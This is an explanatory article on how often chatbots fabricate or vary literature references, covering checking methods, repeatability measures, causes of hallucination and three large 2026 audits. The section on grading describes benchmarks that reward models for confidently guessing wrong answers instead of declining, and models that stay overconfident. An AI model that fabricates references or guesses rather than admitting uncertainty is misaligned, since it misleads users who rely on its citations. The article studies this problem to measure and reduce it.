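# How accurate and repeatable are the references that chatbots give, across sessions and model versions

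## What a chatbot's reference is and how its accuracy and repeatability are measured

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a conversational interface to a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting what is likely to come next. When a user asks for literature on a subject, the chatbot can reply with references that each give authors, a title, a journal or other venue, a year, and often an identifier such as a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that the publisher registers for the work. Some of these references describe works that do not exist. The list also tends to change when the user asks again or when the company replaces the model.

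Accuracy is how well a reference matches a real publication, and repeatability is whether the same request returns the same publications. The two are separate because a model that invented the same paper every time would be repeatable but not accurate.

A model can produce a reference by free recall, using only what it learned in training and with no way to look anything up. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, call this the closed-book setting. A model with search queries the web or a database first, then writes its answer with access to the results. Often the only difference between the two is a single setting. Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini for guidelines in ear, nose and throat medicine. They tested ChatGPT-4.1 with and without web search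 and counted the two configurations as different chatbots. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, did not include search, so their figures cover only free recall.

### Sessions, runs and versions

A session is one conversation, with nothing carried over from earlier ones. This separation matters because a model's input includes everything earlier in the conversation, so it can copy a reference from one of its own previous replies. Pastucha and colleagues opened a new conversation after every question and collected answers on three consecutive days. A run is one answer to a fixed prompt. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, sent each prompt to ten models three times.

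*When AI Cannot Reproduce Itself* (Seetha Ram, 2026) uses a different measure, tracking how references change within five-turn conversations with four of Meta's Llama models. The turns asked, in order, for a summary with its central references, an explanation of those references, a rewrite for graduate students, a version for a twelve-year-old, and three additional papers. Some of the changes it recorded were therefore ones the prompts had requested.

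A model version is one identifiable release of a model, and the name on the screen may not show which release is in use. OpenAI (2026) announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, one of the models in ChatGPT, on May 28 and kept the old name. Developers who reach models through an API, the interface that programs use, have the same problem, because OpenAI can move some names from one model to another. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that on November 24 the company moved the name "chat-latest" to a new snapshot, or frozen copy of a model. The *Changelog* also lists a move on August 6, and OpenAI made another on October 7. Someone who sent the same prompt to "chat-latest" in July, September, late October and December could have tested four models while believing they were one.

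Other model names always refer to the same version. For models before its 4.6 generation, Anthropic put the snapshot date in the full identifier, as in "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929", and offered a shorter alias that points to the most recent snapshot. Later identifiers have no date, but each still refers to one fixed snapshot. Whether the version behind an undated name can change may therefore depend on the company.

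A model's results can change under the same name when requests pass through an intermediary. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested how well models and programs spot false references, and they reached the models through a third-party host. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the real references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, on the same entries. The researchers attribute such differences to drift at the host's end. Earlier tests can't always be repeated either, because nobody outside the company can run a version once it has been withdrawn. OpenAI's *Deprecations* (2026) lists two chat snapshots, of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3, among the models whose withdrawal the company announced in May.

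### The grades of a reference

"Real or fake" is too coarse a verdict, since many references are partly right. Five grades cover most of what the studies distinguish.

| Grade | What a check turns up |
|---|---|
| Correct in every field | Title, authors, venue, year and identifier all belong to one real work |
| Real, with errors | The work exists, but at least one field is wrong, often the coauthors |
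| Real title, identifier leads elsewhere | The work exists, but the DOI or other number belongs to a different one |
| Fabricated | No matching work turns up |
| Declined | The model gives no reference, or says that it cannot give one reliably |

Topaz and colleagues call a reference "verifiable" when its title matches a real paper and at least one identifier leads to that paper. The stricter standard, being correct in every field, also requires the right journal, year and authors. The names must follow the paper's order from the first author on, but the list may end early with "et al." Most failures to meet this standard come from the author list. The journal was right in 97.1% of the verifiable references, but the author list was right in only 51.7% of those with names to check. Typically, the first author was real and the model had invented the rest.

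A wrong identifier is easy to overlook because the reference still looks right. One model gave the exact title of a published cardiovascular study with the number of an orthodontics paper in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical literature. Pastucha and colleagues often found DOIs with only the last digit wrong, which is enough to send the reader to another paper.

The grades do not match exactly from study to study. Pastucha and colleagues count a reference as accurate if the DOI is missing but everything else is right. Topaz and colleagues count a reference with no working identifier as a "partial match", which ranks below even their verifiable grade.

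A fabrication rate also depends on whether refusals are counted in the denominator. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the requests from Topaz and colleagues. It fabricated a reference in 10.2% of all its responses, the lowest rate of the 26 models, but in 21.3% of the responses where it offered one.

### How a reference is checked

A checking program splits the reference into fields and searches for the title in one or more indexes. Besides PubMed, the usual ones are Crossref, where publishers register DOIs; OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works; Semantic Scholar; and Google Scholar. The program scores how similar each returned title is to the one in the reference and accepts a match above some threshold. People then check the doubtful cases, or every case. Topaz and colleagues searched four indexes, set the threshold at 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reviewed every candidate match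 by hand.

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest justification for a cutoff of 0.90. Its program scores how closely two titles match using Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other. In published papers, 0.4% of references scored 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of references written by models. Setting the cutoff slightly below a perfect score allows for typing errors and noise from extracting text from PDFs.

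Other checkers mix several fields into one score. Zhao and colleagues use

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v,

where t is the similarity of the titles, a the overlap of authors' surnames, y the agreement of years and v the similarity of venues. A score of 0.85 or more means "existing" and a score below 0.60 means "fabricated". Between the two lies a third label, "unresolved", for references that the program can neither confirm nor rule out. Naser weights title, authors and year at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 on a scale of 100. He calls a reference confirmed from 80 and probable from 65, and his main results count only the confirmed ones as real.

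Studies can give different labels to a reference that has the exact title, year and venue of a real paper but entirely invented authors. On Naser's scale it scores 60 + 0 + 20 = 80, so it is confirmed. On the scale of Zhao and colleagues it scores 0.60 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.80, so it is unresolved. Xu and colleagues check only titles, so they would call it valid. Each label follows its study's rules, but the labels contribute to very different published rates.

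Checkers sometimes miss works that exist, since no index is complete and absence from one proves little. When Kim and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 call a lookup tool up to five times for each reference, the share of real references it wrongly flagged rose from 12.7% to 43.1%. Models using the tool this way tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found nothing. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when every source lacks it or when the details conflict. Naser had a second model search the web for 75 references that his program had classed as hallucinated, and it found that 8 were real. Of 75 classed as "probable", 71 were real.

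This error matters more when most of the references being checked are real. When Xu and colleagues reviewed 400 model-written references that their program had marked invalid, they overturned 8. When they ran the same program on published papers, 1,301 of the 2,530 references it flagged were real works, and 490 more pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. False alarms made up a larger share of the flags because nearly all of the 2.2 million published references were sound, whereas about half of the model-written ones were invalid. The 1,301 false alarms were only about 0.06% of the published references, but *GHOSTCITE* needed sixteen people and about a month to sort them out. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) uses a method that takes less work. Its first search matched 95.1% of references in a very large body of papers, and instead of judging the ones still unmatched at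 the end one by one, it counts only their rise above the level from before chatbots came into use.

The opposite mistake is to accept a false reference because it nearly matches a real one. Kim and colleagues built test references whose titles differ from a real one by a word or two, which in a long title is a difference right at the 0.9 threshold. They also built references that attach a real DOI to details from elsewhere. A check that only tests whether the DOI works accepts these, and such a check caught only 21.8% of the false references in their main test set. An index can also contain a work that does not exist. Xu and colleagues describe a supposed 2018 article on hardware security that has an entry in Google Scholar because other papers cite it. They found no copy of the article, and its volume and page numbers do not fit the journal.

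"Fabricated" therefore always means "not found by this procedure". Hand-checking shows how inaccurate the automatic label can be. Human reviewers checked 35 references that Zhao and colleagues' program had left unresolved. They judged 16 fabricated and 4 real, and could not settle the other 15.

### Measuring repeatability

The simplest measure of whether two runs returned the same works is the Jaccard index, or overlap. It is the number of references that two lists share, divided by the number of distinct references in either:

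J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The overlap score for two reference lists runs from 0, when they have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical. The researcher has to decide what counts as the same reference. Naser compares titles, so correcting the author names doesn't affect the score, but a work can be counted as two different references if its title is reworded.

Suppose a chatbot answers the same prompt twice and gives ten references each time, seven real and three fabricated. The two lists share five of the real works and none of the fabricated ones.

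| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Shared | Distinct | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All references | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 5/15 = 0.33 |
| Real | 7 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 5/9 = 0.56 |
| Fabricated | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0/6 = 0 |

The two runs are equally accurate, with seven good references out of ten in each, but two thirds of the distinct references appear in only one list. Six of the twenty references are fabricated, a rate of 30%, but counting each distinct reference only once raises the rate to 40%, or six of fifteen. The rate rises because some real references appear in both lists, while each fabricated one appears in only one.

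Any difference in length between two reference lists lowers the index, whatever the reason for it. The paragraphs in Seetha Ram's conversations drew on three papers each, on average. A model that listed those three and then added three more, as the last turn instructed, would score 3/6, or 0.5, for that step.

Xu and colleagues measure stability as 1 minus the ratio of distinct titles to total references across all runs. In the example, this score is 1 − 15/20 = 0.25, while the Jaccard index is 0.33. They describe a score of 1 as perfect consistency, but even identical lists score below 1. If n runs give identical lists with no repeated titles within a list, the score is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.75 for four runs and about 0.92 for twelve. These scores are therefore not directly comparable with Jaccard scores.

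Medical studies often report Fleiss' kappa instead, a statistic that psychologists and physicians use for agreement among several raters. Here the runs play the part of the raters. The formula is

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the share of pairs of runs that received the same verdict, averaged over the questions, and Pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, which is the sum of the squared shares of each verdict. A kappa of 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no better than chance. By a common convention, values up to 0.20 are "slight", those from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", and those above 0.80 "almost perfect".

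What kappa measures depends on which judgments are compared. *Evaluating Source-Based Large Language Models for Preclinical Dermatology Education* computes kappa on the options a model chose in a multiple-choice exam, so agreement means the same answer. References have no fixed set of options, and researchers usually label them "correct" or "incorrect" first, so kappa measures agreement about correctness. Two runs that invent different papers count as agreeing because both are incorrect, and so do two runs that correctly name different real papers. Pastucha and colleagues obtained kappas between 0.01 and 0.32 for their chatbots, which is slight to fair agreement. Those values cannot be converted into the share of references that were repeated across runs.

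Kappa can also be low when runs mostly agree, if nearly all the verdicts are the same. If 95% of verdicts are "correct", chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so runs that agree on 90% of verdicts have a kappa of about zero. In *Comparative assessment of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 for structured ultrasound reporting*, for example, three runs of GPT-4 agreed completely on 84.2% of the structured reports, but a weighted form of kappa was −0.005. Readers therefore need the raw agreement as well before they can interpret a low kappa as instability.

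Answers can agree closely across sessions and still be wrong. *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models* tested Claude on the same dental cases in three separate sessions, and in seven of the cases Claude gave the same wrong stage all three times.

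## Why references are invented and why they change from run to run

A language model writes a reference as it writes any other text, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A procedure called the sampler picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes the next set of probabilities. The probability of a whole reference is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

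p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". No step checks whether the finished reference exists. In free recall the model has no list of publications to consult, only numerical weights that training has adjusted to make text like the training data probable. The format usually comes out right because the training data contain a vast number of references in the same few styles. The content comes out right only when the correct surname, title and journal are also probable continuations.

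*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026) gives an example from marketing. GPT-4.1 invented a paper called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" and attributed it to Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others. Chitturi and Raghunathan are the surnames of real marketing researchers who have published together. A real 2005 article by three other people has a title that begins "RFM and CLV:", and the journal is real too. Each part of the invented reference is a plausible continuation of the part before it.

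A much-cited paper is easier to cite correctly because the training data contain the same continuation many times. The invented numbers below show what a model might compute just before it writes the first author's surname, assuming each surname is one token.

| Candidate surname | Much-cited paper | Obscure paper |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.20 |
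| Fourth | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Fifth | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The chance that two runs give the same surname is the sum of the squared probabilities. For the much-cited paper that is 0.96² + 4 × 0.01² = 0.922, and for the obscure one it is 0.25² + 3 × 0.20² + 0.15² = 0.205. A reference involves several such choices. If there were four, each independent and with these probabilities, two runs would give the same reference about 72% of the time for the much-cited paper and about 0.2% of the time for the obscure one. Real choices are not independent, because a different surname also changes which titles are likely.

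Invention and variation therefore often have the same cause. When training has not made one continuation much more likely than the others, the sampler picks among several, most of which are wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes this pattern as confabulation, in which a model that lacks the knowledge to answer gives arbitrary answers that can contradict each other from one sample to the next. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

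The link is not strict. A model can also give a high probability to something false, and then the error repeats.

### Memorisation and citation counts

If repetition in the training data makes a reference reliable, models should reproduce highly cited papers more accurately. Niimi tested this by asking GPT-4.1, without search, for five "recent academic papers" on each of 20 topics in computer science. The prompt allowed blank fields but gave no option to decline. Niimi then looked up all 100 references in Google Scholar and recorded their citation counts there in October 2025. Fifteen references were correct in every field, 68 described a real work but contained errors, and 17 were fabricated.

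For the real works, Niimi used cosine similarity to measure how closely each reference matched the true record. A program turns both texts into lists of numbers and compares them, and a score near 1 means that the texts are almost identical. The score rose linearly with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75, so citation counts accounted for 56% of the variance. On the fitted line, every tenfold increase in citations adds about 0.2 to the score. However, a fairly high score doesn't guarantee that the details are correct, since one reference scored 0.798 even though its coauthors, journal, volume and page numbers were false.

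Niimi identifies two citation thresholds. An S-shaped curve fitted to the scores reaches its midpoint at about 90 citations, and Niimi describes recall as nearly verbatim from 1,248 citations upward. The higher figure is the citation count of the least-cited paper in the near-perfect group. Errors still occur above it, and all four references that Niimi prints as examples of errors match papers with more than 2,600 citations.

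It is less clear how well citation counts predict fabrication, as opposed to errors of detail. Niimi split 100 references at the median of 818 citations and gave each one 2 points if it was correct, 1 if it had errors and 0 if it was fabricated. The more-cited half averaged 1.245 and the less-cited half 0.725. But a paper that does not exist has no citations, so the 17 fabricated references were presumably all in the less-cited half. Without them, that half would average about 1.09, and most of the gap would disappear.

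Among the 68 references with errors, titles and first authors were the first details to improve as the papers' citation counts rose. Coauthors and journals were almost always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers stayed unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi's explanation is that people often mention a paper's title and first author in running text but rarely give the other details outside a reference list. Topaz and colleagues similarly found that models often get the first author right and invent the rest.

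The year showed almost no correlation with citations (r = 0.04). Niimi suggests that the model fills in a year typical of the topic, but the prompt may be a simpler explanation. It asked for recent papers, and its sample entry was dated 2023. In all four printed errors, GPT-4.1 gave 2023 as the year of a paper from 2020, 2021 or 2022.

Chatbots can also mix up much-cited papers that resemble each other. Ian Goodfellow and his coauthors published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and other researchers have written surveys with similar titles. GPT-4.1 combined these into one reference, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", listing Goodfellow's coauthors and the journal of the 2020 paper. Niimi calls this memory interference.

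The study covers one model, one discipline and 100 references. Niimi could not count how often a paper appears in the training data, so the study uses citation counts as a stand-in. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, also found an advantage for well-known papers, even with search switched on: three models were 27.7 percentage points less accurate on very recent papers than on popular ones. Part of that gap may arise because new papers take time to reach search indexes.

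### Facts that appear once in the training data

Some language models must make errors even if their training data contain none. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved the first version of this mathematical result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extended it to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". The result applies to models straight after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that can't be worked out from a rule.

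The proof starts from an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, which uses the facts that appear only once in a sample to gauge how much the sample missed. If someone collects 1,000 facts at random from a source and 200 of them appear exactly once, about 20% of the next facts from that source will be new.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated language model generates each kind of statement about as often as it occurs in real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because it favors models that give real text a high probability. A model that consistently gave some group of statements too much or too little probability could improve its training score by rescaling those probabilities.

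If 20% of the facts in real text are absent from a model's training data, about 20% of a calibrated model's output must be statements that are also absent from that data. Nearly all of these statements will be false, because the model has no basis for separating true ones from false ones, and far more false ones are possible. For a person's birthday, for example, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

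In the later version, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how miscalibrated the model is. For birthdays, with s = 0.2, E = 364 and N = 100 million, the bound is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model.

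The proof assumes that the training data are free of errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the questions in use resemble those in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these conditions fail. The proof also makes the essential assumption that the correct answers are random and independent of each other, since a model could learn any pattern that connected them. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that in simulations by Miao and Kearns, the amount of novelty in the training data drove hallucination as the theorem predicts.

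The theorem, however, fits references poorly, as both papers acknowledge. Kalai and Vempala point out that even an uncited paper often appears on its authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several indexes. The share of references that appear only once should therefore be low, which brings the bound close to zero. They conclude that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to produce invented references, except perhaps for very recent publications. Kalai and colleagues agree, and suggest that the cause is how models store information. A neural network stores publication titles less reliably than a database built from the same training data.

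Niimi's results fit this second explanation better. A paper with 90 citations has almost certainly appeared in the training data more than once, yet GPT-4.1 was only beginning to reproduce the details of papers cited that often. The theorem doesn't cover such papers, whereas recall from a store with limited capacity could well improve gradually with repetition. The theorem may still matter for details such as page numbers, which appear in fewer places than the title.

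The main theoretical reply disputes the role of calibration. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) keep most of the framework but look at how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. They prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate whether or not it is calibrated. A model that never innovates cannot hallucinate, because the framework assumes that everything in the training data is true. Making a model less calibrated or giving it more training data is therefore not enough to prevent hallucination if it still produces new statements.

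A model that only repeated complete references from error-free training data would therefore fabricate none. Fabrication begins when a model combines parts of those references into new ones, as GPT-4.1 did in the marketing example. But the proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is doubtful here because a paper is more likely to exist if it pairs a researcher with their usual subject than with an unrelated one.

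### Grading that rewards guessing

A finished chatbot can still avoid fabrication by declining to answer. Post-training, the further training that developers do after pretraining, can teach a model to decline. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this.

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's average score whenever it has any chance of being right. With a 5% chance, a model averages 0.05 points by guessing and 0 by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave a little. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 75% likely to be right.

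The paper illustrates the incentive with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Both models took the test twice, the second time with instructions that only correct answers counted and that they should make their best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
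| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rises by about six points with the instruction, while its errors rise from 21% to 77%. How often a model invents an answer therefore depends on when it declines to answer as well as on what it has learned.

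A second experiment covered Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, Gemini's from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When scoring deducted a point for each wrong answer, the method raised all four scores. The models were also overconfident. Without the method, all four scored below zero even when the prompt stated a three-point penalty for each error, which is worse than declining every question.

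These results show that common benchmarks reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing in today's chatbots comes from that reward, because the experiments changed the prompts and the scoring but not the training. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how serious a mistake would be. Developers do not have to follow the incentive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests in the test by Topaz and colleagues.

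### Why the same prompt gives different references

The sampler is the most obvious source of variation, and a setting called temperature controls it. At temperature T, the sampler replaces each probability pᵢ with

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and lower values favour the most likely token. In the table's made-up example, lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of the first surname from 0.96 to 0.9996 for the much-cited paper, but only from 0.25 to 0.30 for the obscure one. The chance that two runs agree on the obscure paper's author rises only from 20.5% to 22%.

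At temperature 0 the sampler always takes the most probable token, so in theory every run gives the same reference, but that reference can still be wrong. If the obscure paper's real author is the second name in the table, every run will give the wrong author. Users can't always choose the temperature, either. Rao and Callison-Burch note that GPT-5 has no temperature setting, and they ran their other two models at 1.0.

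Even at temperature 0, answers vary in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces most of this variation to how servers group requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. In one extreme case, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the software adds numbers. The number of other people using the service can therefore shift a model's probabilities slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text follows from that choice.

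Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the improved version was slower, taking 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

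Some of the eighty versions of the text differ without contradicting each other, since Queens is part of New York City. The experiment also involved no references. But the mechanism suggests that obscure references should be the most likely to change between runs. In the table, the leading candidate for the obscure author is only slightly ahead of three others tied at 0.20, whereas a lead of 0.96 to 0.01 is too large for a rounding error to overturn.

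Two people who type the same question may also be giving the chatbot different inputs. Its probabilities depend on everything in the input, including earlier turns of the conversation and, in products with a memory feature, notes from past conversations. Within a single answer, each reference becomes part of the input for the next, so if the first reference changes, the rest of the list may change too. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer add more text that can vary.

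Finally, the company may have replaced the model. A new version has different weights and so different probabilities for every token, but the name can stay the same, as it did when OpenAI moved the name "chat-latest" to new versions. A user who compares one answer from July with one from December cannot tell a change of model from ordinary sampling. Several runs on each date would help by showing how much the lists vary when the model presumably has not changed. A difference between the dates suggests a new version, or some other change in the service, only if it is clearly larger than the differences within each date.

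## How often references are fabricated in controlled tests

In a controlled test, researchers choose the model and the prompt and check every reference the model gives. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) checked 636 references in short papers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote on 42 subjects, such as e-cigarettes and Stonehenge. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues, 2023) checked 115 references in 30 short medical papers that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote in April 2023. Of these, 47% were fabricated, 46% were real but had errors, and 7% were fully correct. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) checked 176 references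 in six reviews on mental disorders, written by GPT-4o in June 2025, and found that 35 (19.9%) were fabricated. The share was 6% for major depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied much less than depression. Each of those three percentages comes from only two replies, so a single reply with many fabricated references could raise it sharply.

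### Three large audits

Three audits published in 2026 cover far more models and references.

| | Topaz and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Naser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 26 | 13 | 10 |
| Request | Supply the reference missing from a biomedical passage | List 10, 20 or 30 references in a field of computer science | List important or recent papers, or choose five from a supplied list |
| Checked | 24,518 replies | 331,809 references | 69,557 references |
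| No match found | 55.4% | 50.3% | 41.7% |
| Lowest rate | 10.2% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 14.2% (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 11.4% (GPT-5 mini) |
| Highest rate | 98.4% (Ministral 3B) | 94.9% (Hunyuan-A13B) | 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |

Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it in full with an identifier. They ran the models in April and July 2026. Only 14.9% of all replies were correct in every field. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of fully correct replies, at 54.6%, and 11 models stayed below 10%. The five models first released in 2026 fabricated references 35.3% of the time and got every field right 31.8% of the time.

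Models that cite real papers about equally often can differ widely in how accurately they list the authors. Claude Opus 4.6 named a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% of replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 76.6%. Opus 4.6 listed the authors correctly in 78.7% of those references, but Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 28.7%. Sonnet 4.5's errors were usually invented coauthors.

The 24,518 replies all concern the same 69 passages, so the overall rate is less precise than the number of replies suggests. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for this, runs from 50.2% to 60.5%. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the researchers removed was itself a fabrication, which they had found in an earlier study of published papers. Nobody knows which real paper, if any, belongs in those gaps, so the task may be harder than an ordinary request. But any real paper counts as a success,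 whether or not it supports the passage. The researchers adjusted their estimates for the mix of passages, but the adjustment keeps the ratio of 50 to 19, so it can't show whether the two kinds of passage give different rates. When the models fabricated references, they generally made up new ones rather than repeating those already in print.

Xu and colleagues tested models released between December 2024 and September 2025 on 40 fields of computer science. They gave each model an example paper from the field and asked for a set number of related references. The prompt required exactly that number and prohibited empty lists, explanations and apologies, so a model that followed the instructions could not give fewer references, even if it knew too few suitable papers. The prompt also asked for "realistic and credible references", which does not strictly require real ones. Xu and colleagues describe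 their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of everyday use.

The published rates also average runs with web search on and runs with it off. For nine of the thirteen models, the setting changed the rate by less than one percentage point. But GPT-5 gave 42.5% invalid references without search and 59.0% with it, so its published rate of 50.9% describes neither condition. In free recall alone, the thirteen models' rates range from 14.7% to 95.3%.

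### What Naser's totals combine

Naser tested small and mid-sized models on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. In free recall, the models fabricated 55.0% of references when asked for the most important papers on a topic and 74.1% when asked for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025. The rate for all 69,557 references is 41.7%, lower than either of these, so the total must include references from an easier task unless one of the published figures is wrong.

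The appendix describes such a task, in which Naser also gave the models lists of candidate papers and told them to choose the five most relevant and add none of their own. A model that follows this instruction only has to copy references from the list. Even if every reference from this task was real and free recall never did worse than 55.0%, free recall could account for at most 41.7/55.0, or 76%, of the total. At least 24% must have come from the supplied lists.

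The true share is probably larger. Of each model's 1,515 replies, 606 were free recall (101 topics × two prompts × three runs), 303 were from a control condition, and in the remaining 606 the model chose from a list. At five references per reply, ten models would have produced 30,300 references from lists, or 44% of the total.

This affects the ranking of models as well as the average. GPT-5 mini has the lowest published rate, 11.4%, but it gave only 3,555 references. If it chose five papers from every list, as instructed, 3,030 of them were copied from the lists and only about 525 came from free recall. 406 of its references had no match, so its free-recall rate could be several times the published one. Llama 4 Scout gave 8,952 references, so most must have come from free recall. Naser suggests that the GPT-5 models may cite only when they are confident, which is possible, but the supplied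 lists would produce the same pattern.

Naser's matching rule, by contrast, inflates the rates. Of the references he counts as hallucinated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, just below his cutoff of 80, and nearly all of those he checked in that band were real. Lowering the cutoff to 65 reduces the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4% and narrows the range across models from 11.4–56.8% to 9.3–23.8%. Kimi K2.5 then replaces Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model with the highest rate.

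A rough estimate can allow for both problems. If the lists supplied 30,300 references, all of them real, the 12,089 references that scored below 65 would make up 31% of the remaining 39,257. That is well above the 17.4% for all tasks together, but well below the published free-recall rates of 55.0% and 74.1%, which use the stricter cutoff.

### The same models in different audits

Some models appear in more than one audit, so readers can see how much audit design affects the results. The table shows the share of references that each audit accepted as real. For Xu and colleagues, it includes only the runs without search.

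| Model | Naser | Xu and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.1% | 85.3% | 45.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.5% | 55.8% | 36.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50.6% | Not tested | 2.2% |

Llama 4 Scout looks mediocre in one audit and almost useless in another. Part of the difference arises because Topaz and colleagues also require an identifier that leads to the right paper. The tasks also matter, since a model asked for important papers on a broad topic can name famous ones, whereas filling a gap in a particular passage requires something specific. The supplied lists presumably helped as well. DeepSeek-V3.1 ranks first in all three columns, so the audits are more consistent in the order of these models than in their rates.

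Two tests of a newer model, GPT-5.5, gave more similar results. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave the model the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 1,000 published papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, without search. They could verify 78.3% of the references it gave at low reasoning effort. Topaz and colleagues accepted 75.8% of GPT-5.5's replies as verifiable, although they asked for one reference at a time and only in biomedicine. By their stricter standard, 48.1% of its replies were correct in every bibliographic field.

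### Field and topic

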